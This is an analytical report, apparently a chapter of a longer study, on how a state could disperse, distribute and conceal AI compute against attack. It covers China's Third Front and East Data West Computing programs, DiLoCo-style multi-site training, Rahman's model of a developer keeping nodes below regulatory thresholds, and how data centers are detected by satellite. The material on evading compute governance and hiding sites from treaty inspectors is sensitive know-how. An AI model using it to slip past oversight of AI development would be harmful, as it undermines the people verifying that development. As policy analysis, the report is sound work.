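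The effect lasted for decades. In places where Third Front plants employed one percentage point more of the workforce in 1985, private manufacturers employed 2.1 points more in 2004, when the average share was only 2.7%. Private firms there were also about 10% more productive, and manufacturing wages were about 3% higher. Former employees of the state plants took their skills to new firms, and the plants gave those firms suppliers and customers.

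In Shiyan, for example, private manufacturers employed 5.6% of workers in 2004, compared with 2% in Xiangxi, the site that planners had rejected. Chen, who researches local development in China, reaches a similar view in *Mianyang* about a city in Sichuan.

The country as a whole can lose despite these gains. Suppose a factory would produce 100 units of output a year in Shanghai but only 60 in a mountain valley, and in either place new firms nearby would add another 20. The valley gains 80 units, but the country loses 40. Scattering could still raise national output if a factory did much more for a poor region than for a rich one. Fan and Zou tested this within the Third Front region and found about the same benefit in places that had started poorer as in those that had started richer. The region was also much less productive than the rest of China. Fan and Zou (2021) conclude in the published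 version, *Industrialization from scratch*, that the program reduced regional inequality but probably lowered national efficiency.

None of this settles whether the Third Front was a mistake, because its purpose was security. Fire insurance is not necessarily a waste of money if there is never a fire. Meyskens makes a similar point by comparing the program with the huge nuclear arsenals that Washington and Moscow built in the same years. The program could also have signalled to both governments that China would fight a long war.

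Naughton doubts that the Third Front's small, half-finished machinery plants in remote valleys would have mattered after a nuclear attack on China's large cities, and he finds that the program never brought any concrete military benefit. Dispersing factories protects little wartime output if they produce almost nothing in peacetime.

### What happened when the bombs did fall

Germany scattered its aircraft industry while it was being bombed. American bombers attacked its main aircraft factories in force in February 1944, and the government broke up the big plants into hundreds of smaller workshops, some of them in tunnels, forests and disused mills. Production kept rising, from about 15,600 aircraft in 1942 to about 25,000 in 1943 and nearly 40,000 in 1944.

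These totals overstate the benefit of dispersal, because Germany was also moving workers and materials into aircraft production and switching from large bombers to small fighters, which are quicker to build. Dispersal made each workshop a poor target, but it required extra tools and supervisors. It also made the railways a better target, because parts had to travel by rail to the assembly plants. When Allied bombers wrecked the railways in the autumn of 1944, the plants could no longer get the fuselages, wings and engines they needed, and production fell. Meanwhile, a fuel shortage kept many finished fighters on the ground.

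The Soviet Union had waited until it was attacked before moving its arms industry. About 80% of that industry was in the west of the country when Germany invaded in 1941, according to figures Naughton cites, and the state moved more than a third of that capacity east within about a year. It bore the expense of moving only once, when the invasion made it necessary. It could wait because it had time and space to retreat, and because the east already had industry and railways. A state that expects missiles rather than tanks may have only a few days to move its industry.

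### What would carry over to data centers

Compute is much easier to scatter than truck production. Factories in remote valleys had to haul ore, coal and parts, but a data center's inputs, apart from electricity and replacement equipment, arrive over a cable. A 100-terabyte training dataset crosses a 100-gigabit-per-second link in a little over two hours. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km through optical fibre, a delay a chatbot user would not notice. Researchers can work remotely from Beijing or Hangzhou, so a state doesn't have to send its best people to the mountains as Mao did. A single training run is harder to split across sites because its chips exchange data at every step.

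Duplicating services adds little to the cost. If the state splits the earlier gigawatt campus, with its five large transformers, into ten 100 MW sites, each site needs two smaller transformers in case one fails. At an assumed $5 million each, the twenty transformers cost $100 million, compared with $50 million for the original five. If the ten sites also need 1,800 more technicians and guards than one campus, at $50,000 a year each, that adds $450 million over five years. These additions come to less than 2% of the campus's $30 billion price.

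Low use is much more expensive. Every ten-percentage-point drop in the share of time the chips are in use because of scattering wastes about $3 billion of the same investment. Mao's planners could fill a valley with machinery that nobody needed, and a government can do the same with chips if it builds data centers in poor regions far from its AI companies.

### East Data, West Computing

China already has a program for moving data centers inland. The government launched East Data, West Computing in February 2022, when it approved eight national computing hubs containing ten data center clusters. Three hubs are around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. The other five are Chengdu–Chongqing, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. Most of those five are in or near the old Third Front region. Three of the sites already discussed belong to the program's clusters: Huawei's campus at Horinger,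 Alibaba's at Zhangbei and Tencent's partly buried halls in Guizhou.

The planners gave economic and environmental reasons. Most users of computing are in the east, where land and power are scarce, while the west has cheap land, a cooler climate and more wind and solar power than it can use. The government wanted to move work that can tolerate a delay, such as storage, backups and data analysis, to the west, and it hoped this would bring investment to poorer provinces. The documents' references to security are mainly about protecting data and networks.

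The choice of sites fits this explanation better than a military one. The government published the names of the clusters and told companies to concentrate their data centers there, while Third Front planners hid and dispersed their factories. Inner Mongolia has cheap coal and wind power and is close to Beijing, but it would have been a strange choice in the 1960s, when China's leaders feared that Soviet troops would invade across its border.

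A newer policy is closer to Mao's idea. In a resolution of July 2024, the Communist Party promised to "develop China's strategic hinterland and ensure backup plans for key industries". The South China Morning Post reports that some observers call this a "new third front" and see a possible military purpose, but that its main aim appears to be economic security, given American restrictions on technology. The plan could also help in a war, because an inland backup factory could replace one lost to a missile as well as one lost to sanctions.

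Many of the western data centers have stood partly empty. The government asked the clusters to fill at least 65% of their rack space, but estimates from 2025 put the use of many inland sites at 20 to 30%. Local governments and investors had rushed to build, and often installed too few chips in one place to train a large model, or a mixture that is hard to program. The government has since tried to connect the sites in a national network that would sell their idle computing capacity. These figures go out of date quickly because demand for AI has grown fast. The share of rack space filled also differs from the share of chips in use.

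The loss from underused sites depends on whether chips or only buildings stand idle. Suppose a state has 1 million H100-equivalents that run 80% of the time, and moves a fifth of them to sites where they run only 30% of the time. It loses an eighth of its computing, equal to 100,000 H100-equivalents running full time. An empty hall wastes much less, because the building and its power supply are a small part of the total cost. In a crisis, the state could move chips there from a threatened site, although most older halls would need new cooling first.

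### Compute in other countries

A state can also disperse its compute by renting some of it abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents this way. They rent mostly in Southeast Asia because American export controls keep the best chips out of China, and because they have customers in the region. There is no sign that anyone chose these sites for protection from attack.

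Data centers in third countries offer some protection, because to bomb them the leading power would have to attack a country that is not its enemy and possibly destroy its own companies' property. This is a strong but incomplete deterrent, since Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the Emirates. The leading power can also cut off access without an attack, by regulating cloud companies or pressuring the host government.

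How much the foreign compute adds therefore depends on the kind of conflict. If all of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China were as exposed as the single site in the first example, an attack on them would leave about 340,000, or 19%. If the chance of losing access abroad were 30%, the foreign sites would add another 700,000 on average, about twice what was left at home. A 30% chance might be realistic if the attack were covert and both sides wanted to keep trading. In an open war the chance would be closer to 90%, and the foreign sites would add only 100,000 on average.

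Cutting off access is also cheaper and less dangerous than sabotage, so the leading power would probably try it first. The trailing power may therefore lose its rented compute before anyone attacks a site in China. Until then, rented compute is best suited to work that the trailing power can tolerate losing or exposing, such as running commercial models for foreign customers, which would free chips at home for training.

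## Training one model across distant sites

A state can easily scatter the chips that serve its users, but a large training run is harder to split because its chips exchange data at every step. Recent work suggests that a few dozen large sites can share a run with little loss of efficiency if fast cables join them, though most engineers used to assume that such a run needed a single campus. Thousands of small sites on the ordinary internet can also share a run, but they waste much of their computing power.

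### How chips share a run

Engineers divide the work of training in two ways. They split the model across a group of chips, because its weights do not fit in one chip's memory. These chips exchange intermediate results many times within each training step, which requires links that exist only inside a building. Engineers also run many such groups in parallel, each with a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and its own share of the training text. This second method, data-parallel training, is easier to spread over long distances.

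At each step, every replica calculates a gradient, a list of how much a small change in each weight would change the model's error. The replicas average their gradients, and an optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into new weights, makes the same change to every replica, so they stay identical. Without the averaging, each replica would learn only from its own text, and their weights would diverge.

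Replicas usually average their gradients by passing partial sums around a ring. With one replica at each of n sites, each site sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradient. That is equal to the gradient's size for two sites, 1.75 times its size for eight, and always less than twice. A state can therefore add sites to the ring without overloading the cables between the existing ones.

### Bandwidth and delay

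Distance alone adds little delay to training. A signal crosses 4,800 km of fibre in 24 milliseconds, while a step in a very large run can take several seconds. Bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, is the tighter constraint.

Suppose two sites train a model with one trillion parameters (another word for weights), and each step takes 5 seconds of computing. At 32 bits per number, the gradient is 32 trillion bits. A link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) would take 320 seconds to carry it, and the chips would wait during the transfer.

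The sites can send fewer bits per number, exchange data less often, or both. The table shows the effect of each change if the chips sit idle during every exchange.

| Bits per parameter | Exchange | Time per exchange | Computing between exchanges | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Every step | 320 s | 5 s | 1.5% |
| 4 | Every step | 40 s | 5 s | 11% |
| 32 | Every 100 steps | 320 s | 500 s | 61% |
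| 4 | Every 100 steps | 40 s | 500 s | 93% |

Using fewer bits for each number sent between sites does not change the training method much, but exchanging the numbers only every 100 steps does, because the sites' copies of the model differ between exchanges. A state with enough money can avoid that complication by laying cables with more capacity.

### Large sites on dedicated fibre

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works out the fibre needed for an extreme case, a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites are joined by 4,800 km of fibre, and each is next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains for 100 days.

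Epoch AI estimates that each training step would take about 5 seconds and allows a quarter of a second for the exchange between sites. Neighbouring sites would then need a link of 6 million Gbps, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Even if the chips were idle during the exchange, the run would take at most 5% longer, or five days.

Connecting the sites would add less than 1% to the cost of the buildings, even before counting the servers. Burying the fibre would cost about $290 million and the switches another $120 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

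The design exists only on paper, and its weakest assumption is that each training step lasts 5 seconds. Epoch AI gets that figure by assuming that the run can usefully process 1.1 billion tokens (pieces of words) per step, which it extrapolates from much smaller runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used at most 63 million per step to train its V3 model. If the useful amount were a tenth of Epoch AI's figure, each step would take half a second, and the same exchange between sites would lengthen the run by almost half. To avoid that, the state would have to lay more fibre or have the sites exchange data less often.

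A trailing power would start with something much smaller. In Epoch AI's design, each pair of fibres carries about 51,000 Gbps, so three pairs could exchange the trillion-parameter model's gradients in about 0.2 seconds, or 4% of a 5-second step. Companies already split training runs on a modest scale. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centers 1,000 km apart.

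Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can find the power. A long network adds points of failure and needs permits from many authorities, and a future training method might require more communication than the cables allow. A national government would have less trouble getting the permits. Unlike an American company, it also expects someone to attack a single campus, which gives it a reason to accept the other drawbacks.

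### DiLoCo, step by step

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, lets sites exchange data rarely. *DiLoCo* (2023) introduced the method, which builds on older techniques for training on scattered devices. A round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same global weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone on its own text for H steps, using an ordinary optimizer. Site m ends up with its own weights, θₘ.
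3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting ones. The difference, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, captures everything the site learned in that round.
4. The sites average their differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M, where M is the number of sites.
5. An outer optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every site begins the next round from the new weights.

If the outer optimizer just subtracted Δ from θ, the new weights would be the average of the sites' weights. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, keeping a running total of past updates and moving further in directions that persist from round to round. This produces much better models than plain averaging.

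The sites exchange data once per round, so a round of 100 steps cuts the traffic a hundredfold. *DiLoCo* tested rounds of 50 to 2,000 steps and settled on 500, but its largest model had only 400 million parameters. Later experiments at larger scales mostly used rounds of 24 to 100 steps.

All the traffic still came in one burst at the end of the round, and the chips waited for it. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments that the sites exchange one after another. The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later. The method also compresses each number it sends to 4 bits.

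In the trillion-parameter example, the sites could divide the model into 100 fragments and exchange one per step. A fragment takes 0.4 seconds to cross the link, well within a 5-second step, so the chips never wait. Traffic would average 8 Gbps instead of arriving in a 40-second burst. With ten sites in a ring, it would average about 14 Gbps, which an ordinary telecoms network can carry.

Sites can compress the updates they exchange only so far before the model gets worse. When Google researchers tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model, sending 4 bits per number raised the model's error by 0.09% and sending 2 bits raised it by 32%. A site can compress its updates further if it stores what it left out and adds it to a later update.

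Douillard and colleagues simulated training a 100-billion-parameter model. Keeping the chips computing 95% of the time required 300 Gbps between sites with ordinary data-parallel training and 1 to 5 Gbps with all three changes. Their real training runs used only two replicas and models of at most 4 billion parameters.

### Losing a site in the middle of a run

In these versions of DiLoCo, all sites still have to finish each round together. If a missile hit one site, the others would stop until engineers removed that site from the run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the method so that no site waits for any other.

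Each site, called a learner, trains continuously and reports its progress to a central program, the syncer. When a fragment is due for an update, the syncer waits for a minimum number of learners to report, which can be as low as one, and then a little longer for slower ones. It collects their versions of the fragment, combines them with more weight on learners that have processed more text, and sends back the result. A missing learner gets a weight of zero, and the run continues without it.

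A learner that returns after a long absence needs a copy of the weights and optimizer state from a healthy learner, which together contain three numbers for every parameter. In the trillion-parameter example, that is 96 trillion bits at full precision, which would take 16 minutes to send over a 100 Gbps link. The other learners can keep training for one full round, about eight minutes, but would then have to wait for the rest of the transfer.

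Google's headline figures for the system come from separate experiments. In one, eight learners in four regions of the United States trained a 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Google's own summary, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links. The paper itself calls the comparison somewhat contrived, since anyone planning a conventional run would have arranged more bandwidth. It reports the run's speed but no test of the finished model.

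The evidence on quality comes from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Google's main comparison, the average score on text and image benchmarks was 64.1% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with data-parallel training. This gap is too small to be meaningful, because scores on single benchmarks varied by several points between similar runs. After further training to make the models useful, the gaps were larger, but neither method was consistently better. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 18.6 on a test of knowledge and 35.4 on a test of mathematics, while the data-parallel model scored 21.4 and 23.8.

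The resilience figures come from a simulation of 1.2 million chips in which each chip fails about once a year, so one fails every 26 seconds on average. With eight learners, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful training. The fairer comparison is with a conventional run that can drop broken chips and continue, which reached 58%. Google's summary instead gives 27%, the figure for a conventional run that stops completely at every failure.

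The advantage comes from the smaller groups. Eight learners with 150,000 chips each waste about as much time on failures as a single conventional run on 150,000 chips. This holds only while failures strike one learner at a time, and a saboteur would try to hit several at once. Unlike a breakdown, an attack may also remove a site for good. Google's researchers also removed whole learners during training, and the run continued until those learners came back.

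None of these tests destroyed the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors that the designers chose for their reliability. If a run lost the syncer completely, it would have to resume from a checkpoint. A state could keep a standby copy at another site quite cheaply, since the syncer needs enough memory to hold the model but no AI chips.

#### Mixed chips and late arrivals

A run that does not require identical sites suits a country with a mixture of chips. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a small model on two generations of Google chips, with the slowest learners 18% behind the fastest. When all eight learners waited for each other, the chips were busy 84% of the time. Without any waiting, they were busy all the time, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short wait for slower learners kept the chips fully busy and brought the score back to 37.0.

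China's mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips would be more awkward, because the two need different software and their speeds differ by more than 18%. But each site could use only one kind of chip, so only the updates sent between sites would have to be compatible.

Sites can also join a run partway through. In another test, the researchers doubled the number of learners for part of the run, and training took 25% less time. The same change saved no time with data-parallel training. A government that requisitions commercial data centers after an attack could add them to a run already under way.

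### What each extra site costs

Averaging the models trained at separate sites becomes less useful as the number of sites grows. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* by training models of different sizes with one to eight replicas that synchronized every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher the error was than with data-parallel training on the same amount of text.

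| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks as the model gets larger. Charles and colleagues predicted that DiLoCo with two replicas would do better than data-parallel training for models above a few billion parameters, and their runs with 4-billion- and 10-billion-parameter models confirmed it.

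Even a 1% higher error takes a lot of extra compute to remove, because a model's error falls slowly as training compute increases. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from the same experiments that a run with eight replicas needs 1.5 times as much compute as a run with one to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase multiplies the compute needed by 1.5 again, ten sites need about 1.6 times as much compute as one, 23 sites need 1.8 times and 10,000 need 6 times.

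These multiples are probably too high for a few large sites. The experiments behind them used small models, and a frontier model is hundreds of times larger. Google's later tests with eight learners found no clear loss of quality, but benchmark scores are less sensitive than error and could easily miss a 1% difference. No one has published a DiLoCo run with a trillion parameters, so the penalty at that scale is unknown.

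Part of the penalty arises because sites that train alone for a while change their weights in almost unrelated directions. The average of M equally long updates in unrelated directions is shorter than each update by a factor of √M, so with eight sites it is about a third as long. Google's newer version corrects for this by averaging length and direction separately. The correction helped most with 16 learners, though quality was still slightly worse at that number. *MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues) lost less quality with many replicas by using a different inner optimizer, in tests on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

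A state can also reduce the number of replicas by joining nearby sites with high-bandwidth cables, so that each cluster trains as a single replica. Grouping its ten sites into four clusters would lose less efficiency than keeping them separate, but an attack on one site would interrupt its whole cluster.

### Thousands of small nodes on the internet

Some developers have gone much further and trained models on computers that belong to different owners and communicate over ordinary internet connections. The largest such run produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join or leave the run while the model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026).

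Each participant trained alone for 30 steps and then shared a compressed update. From each block of 4,096 numbers, it sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This cut each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The participant stored what it left out and added most of that to the next update. An update for the whole model was about 2 gigabytes, which takes less than three minutes to upload at 100 megabits per second (Mbps).

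Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B on a broad knowledge test (67.1% against 65.6%) but lower on tests of common sense (80.6% against 84.3% on one of them). Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because the models were trained on different data. The result shows that the method works at 72 billion parameters, but because Llama 2 dates from 2023, it does not show that the method can match a current frontier model.

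Faster versions of DiLoCo save less on slow connections. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested Streaming DiLoCo's method of continuing to train during an exchange. On a 100 Mbps link, the chips were busy 36% of the time with or without this method, and on a 200 Mbps link it raised the share from 53% to 54%. An exchange on such a link takes far longer than the few training steps that can safely overlap with it.

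#### The MIRI efficiency model

The most detailed estimate of how much compute small nodes waste comes from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It models a developer who wants to avoid regulation by keeping every node below 16 H100-equivalents. The nodes have ordinary 100 Mbps connections, and training can take up to two years.

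The model multiplies the raw number of calculations by an efficiency η, itself the product of several factors:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

It then applies a separate correction, χ, for models that are too small for the amount of training they receive.

| Factor | Source of the loss | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| η_H | Copies drift apart between exchanges | 0.90–0.98 |
| η_comp | Compressed updates are less accurate | 0.99 |
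| η_rep | Averaging many separately trained copies | 0.15–0.90 |
| η_act | Nodes that share one copy compress the results they pass on | 0.56 in a pessimistic case, 1 if each node has its own copy |
| χ | The model is too small for its training budget | 0.21–0.98 |

The sync factor, η_H = 1 − α log₁₀(H), falls with the logarithm of H, the number of local steps between exchanges. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so taking 50 local steps lowers the factor by about 9%. Compression causes almost no loss, in line with Covenant-72B. In most runs, nearly all of the loss in η comes from η_rep, the penalty for the number of copies.

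The correction χ arises because each node has limited memory. A node has to hold the whole model and the optimizer state, which take about 12 bytes per parameter at full precision. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for roughly 100 billion parameters. A developer with more computing power than a model of that size can use well either overtrains it, with diminishing returns, or splits a larger model across several nodes and incurs the η_act penalty.

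For a run of 10^25 operations, about half of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, the cheapest arrangement is 34 nodes with 16 Nvidia GH200 chips each. The hardware costs $31 million, about three times as much as a single cluster's would, because the arrangement's efficiency is 0.37. The correction for overtraining is a further factor of 0.63. Rahman considers this correction too harsh for modest overtraining, because a developer who expects many users saves money by running a smaller, longer-trained model, but the model in this run gets seven times the ideal amount of training.

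The same run needs 16 nodes and costs $13 million with 1 Gbps of bandwidth per node, but needs 3,082 nodes and costs $2.8 billion with 10 Mbps. A government that controls the national network can easily give each of its nodes 1 Gbps, so dispersal need not triple the cost.

The model's estimates are least reliable for the largest training runs, where they matter most. Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to as many as 250 times more replicas. Covenant-72B, which came out after he built the first version, did better than he had assumed in some respects. He also assumes that all nodes finish each round at the same time and that the developer never runs out of good text.

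The two-year schedule makes small nodes look better than they are, and the distortion is greater if the developer is a state in a race. Rahman calculates that, at current rates of progress, a run should last no more than about four and a half months, because a run started later on better chips would overtake a longer one. Finishing in that time takes more than five times as many nodes, and efficiency falls further.

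#### Why a state would choose fewer, larger sites

Training runs over the internet stay small for lack of chips, not because of technique or bandwidth. Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that frontier-scale training over the internet was probably feasible, but that volunteer networks were unlikely to gather enough chips for it this decade. The largest internet runs at that time had used about a thousandth of the compute of the biggest frontier models. A government that already controls its country's chips does not need volunteers, but it also has little reason to split its chips into such small groups.

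In the earlier example, a state spread 1 million H100-equivalents over ten moderately protected sites and could expect 75% to survive an attack. With wide fibre and a 5% loss from slower exchanges, the survivors could do about 71% of the original training work. If the state instead spread the chips over 62,500 nodes of 16 each, it could do only 37% of the work before any attack, even at the efficiency Rahman estimates for just 34 nodes. With 62,500 nodes it would do worse.

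| | A few dozen large sites | Thousands of small nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Dedicated fibre, or a few leased lines with DiLoCo | Ordinary internet |
| Compute per site | Tens or hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents | About 16 H100-equivalents |
| Extra compute for the same model | About 5% with wide fibre, perhaps 1.6–1.8 times with DiLoCo | About 3 times at 10^25 operations, more for larger runs |
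| Memory limits the model's size | No | Yes |
| Largest real test | 12 billion parameters in four US regions for DiLoCo | 72 billion parameters |

Small nodes might still be attractive if large sites could not survive and small ones proved much harder to find. The heavy penalty applies to training one large model, not to running many separate small experiments or finished models that fit on a single node.

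### Reinforcement learning

Companies use a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread across sites. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training step makes the better attempts more likely. Most of the compute goes into writing the attempts, which each group of chips can do on its own.

The traffic is also light. A site that writes attempts has to receive new weights from time to time and send back text. New weights for a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per number take 80 seconds to send over a 100 Gbps link, and the text is far smaller. Training still works if the attempts come from weights that are a few updates old.

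Prime Intellect tested scattered reinforcement learning with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes helped generate the attempts the model was trained on, and generating them took four times as much compute as the training. The company trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in one place, however, so the scattered approach has not yet become its standard practice.

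A state that fears attack could put the training step, which would need a fifth of the compute if INTELLECT-2's ratio holds, in a well-protected site, perhaps underground, and spread the generation over many exposed sites. Losing a generating site would then slow the run in proportion to the site's size without stopping it. However, every generating site needs a full copy of the weights, so adding sites creates more places from which the weights could be stolen.

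### Cables as targets

A training run spread across several sites depends on the cables between them, and no one can guard thousands of kilometres of fibre. Someone with a digger can cut a cable and claim it was an accident. The signal also needs amplifying about every 80 km, usually in an unstaffed hut, which means about 60 huts along the 4,800 km network Epoch AI describes.

If the sites are linked in a ring, they all stay connected when one cable breaks, but two breaks split them into separate groups. Repair crews can usually splice a cut cable within a day, so an attacker who wants a long interruption has to keep cutting cables or destroy many huts at once.

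DiLoCo makes a good fallback for such an interruption. A conventional run of the trillion-parameter model across ten sites needs more than 100,000 Gbps between neighbours, which only the dedicated fibre could carry. The DiLoCo version needs about 14 Gbps, which the state can send over any surviving route in the public telecoms network. The run would be less efficient until crews repaired the cables, but it would not stop. Engineers would have to prepare the switch in advance, because the outer optimizer needs its own settings and a badly tuned run can diverge, meaning its error grows instead of shrinking. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports this problem in runs that trained during exchanges without dividing the model into fragments.

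The cables also let a fault at one site spread to the rest. An intruder who tampers with one site's updates corrupts the shared model, and every other site then trains on the damaged weights. The Covenant-72B training run needed defenses against this from the start because it accepted updates from strangers. A validator checked a sample of the updates by measuring whether they reduced the model's error on a small batch of text, and the software scaled each update by the typical size of the others so no participant could dominate the average. A state could apply the same checks to its own sites, although a patient saboteur could still send updates that look useful and do harm slowly.

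## Keeping the location of data centers secret

An attacker has to locate a cable or server hall before cutting or bombing it. Hiding sites lowers *f*, the probability in the survival formula that the attacker finds them. Published research suggests that hiding is feasible for small sites but much harder above about 10 MW, where the cooling equipment starts to make a building recognizable as a data center.

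Most of this research is about how inspectors could catch a state that cheats on an AI treaty. A saboteur has a harder job, because an inspector can prove a violation by finding one undeclared site, but a saboteur must locate most of a program's compute to stop it.

### What open-source mapping has found

Epoch AI's map of frontier data centers shows how much outsiders can learn without spies. When the map launched in November 2025, it listed 13 sites, all in the United States (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that the early map covered 15% of the world's AI chips. By 3 December 2026, it covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

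Epoch AI's researchers usually start looking for a data center with a news story, a company announcement or a building permit. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land in satellite images of the county and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While searching for a Meta site in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

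They need such hints because searching everywhere is expensive. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. At the lowest price, imaging all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost about $144 million. A government with its own reconnaissance satellites does not have to pay these prices.

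A major intelligence service therefore knows about at least 46% of the world's compute, since it can add its own images, intercepted messages and informants to Epoch AI's map. Much of the compute missing from the map is not hidden. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and has yet to find many smaller ones.

The figure is less informative about China, because most of the sites on the map are American. Horinger and Zhangbei, the two Chinese sites in the earlier table, hold only about 12% of the compute inside China.

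### How a site gives itself away

#### Construction and excavated rock

A data center is easiest to notice during construction. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 metres per pixel, show cleared land and new roofs. FAS used them with sharper images to follow a 100 MW data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. An image from the day before the company announced the project showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

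Images taken before the roof goes on can even show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. Providers keep old images, so an analyst who learns of a site years later can still examine its construction.

However, the analysts studying the Ajman site knew where to look. The earliest image shows only fenced yards and storage units near a housing development. FAS concludes that satellite images are better for following known sites than for finding new ones.

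Building underground hides the halls but leaves a pile of excavated rock. Suppose the halls are 8 metres high and have the floor area estimated earlier, and the rock expands by half when broken. A 10 MW site would yield about 9,000 cubic metres, or 600 truckloads, which could pass for waste from an ordinary building project. A gigawatt site would yield over 900,000 cubic metres. Piled five metres high, that would cover about 26 football pitches, not counting rock from the access tunnels.

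#### Cooling equipment

Once a site is running, its cooling equipment is the best clue that it is a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this equipment becomes conspicuous at around 10 MW, the power that 10,000 H100s need. Such a site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

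| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Chance of recognising the site from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large arrays of towers or chillers | High, and hard to reduce |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | High unless the owner disguises it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Low |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Close to none |

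The 10 MW threshold is based on one test. Joshua Clymer wrote a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single open study can't show how small a site an intelligence agency could find.

Recognising a data center is also easier than finding one in a whole country. Suppose a program wrongly flags one building in 200. If 200,000 buildings in the country could hold a 10 MW site, analysts have to check 1,000 false alarms, which is manageable. If the sites are the size of a shipping container and could be in any of 10 million buildings, they have to check 50,000.

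Cooling equipment also reveals how large a site is. Epoch AI's researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans and compare them with manufacturers' specifications. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. About 80% of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true power. An estimate can be far off if analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 GW. The method also doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

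Chip efficiency matters for concealment because a site stands out for its power use rather than its compute. A 10 MW site with Huawei chips like those at Horinger holds less than half as much compute as one with Nvidia B200s.

#### Power and heat

A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. An electricity company would notice a steady 10 MW load, but the load could also belong to a chemical plant, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. A 1 MW data center's load resembles that of a large hospital or a cold store. A foreign intelligence service would also have to steal the electricity company's records to get this data.

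A site that generates its own power stays out of those records but has more equipment outdoors. Aerial photographs in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which had permission for 15. In China a roof often covers the substation, but Epoch AI notes that the cables leaving the building are still visible.

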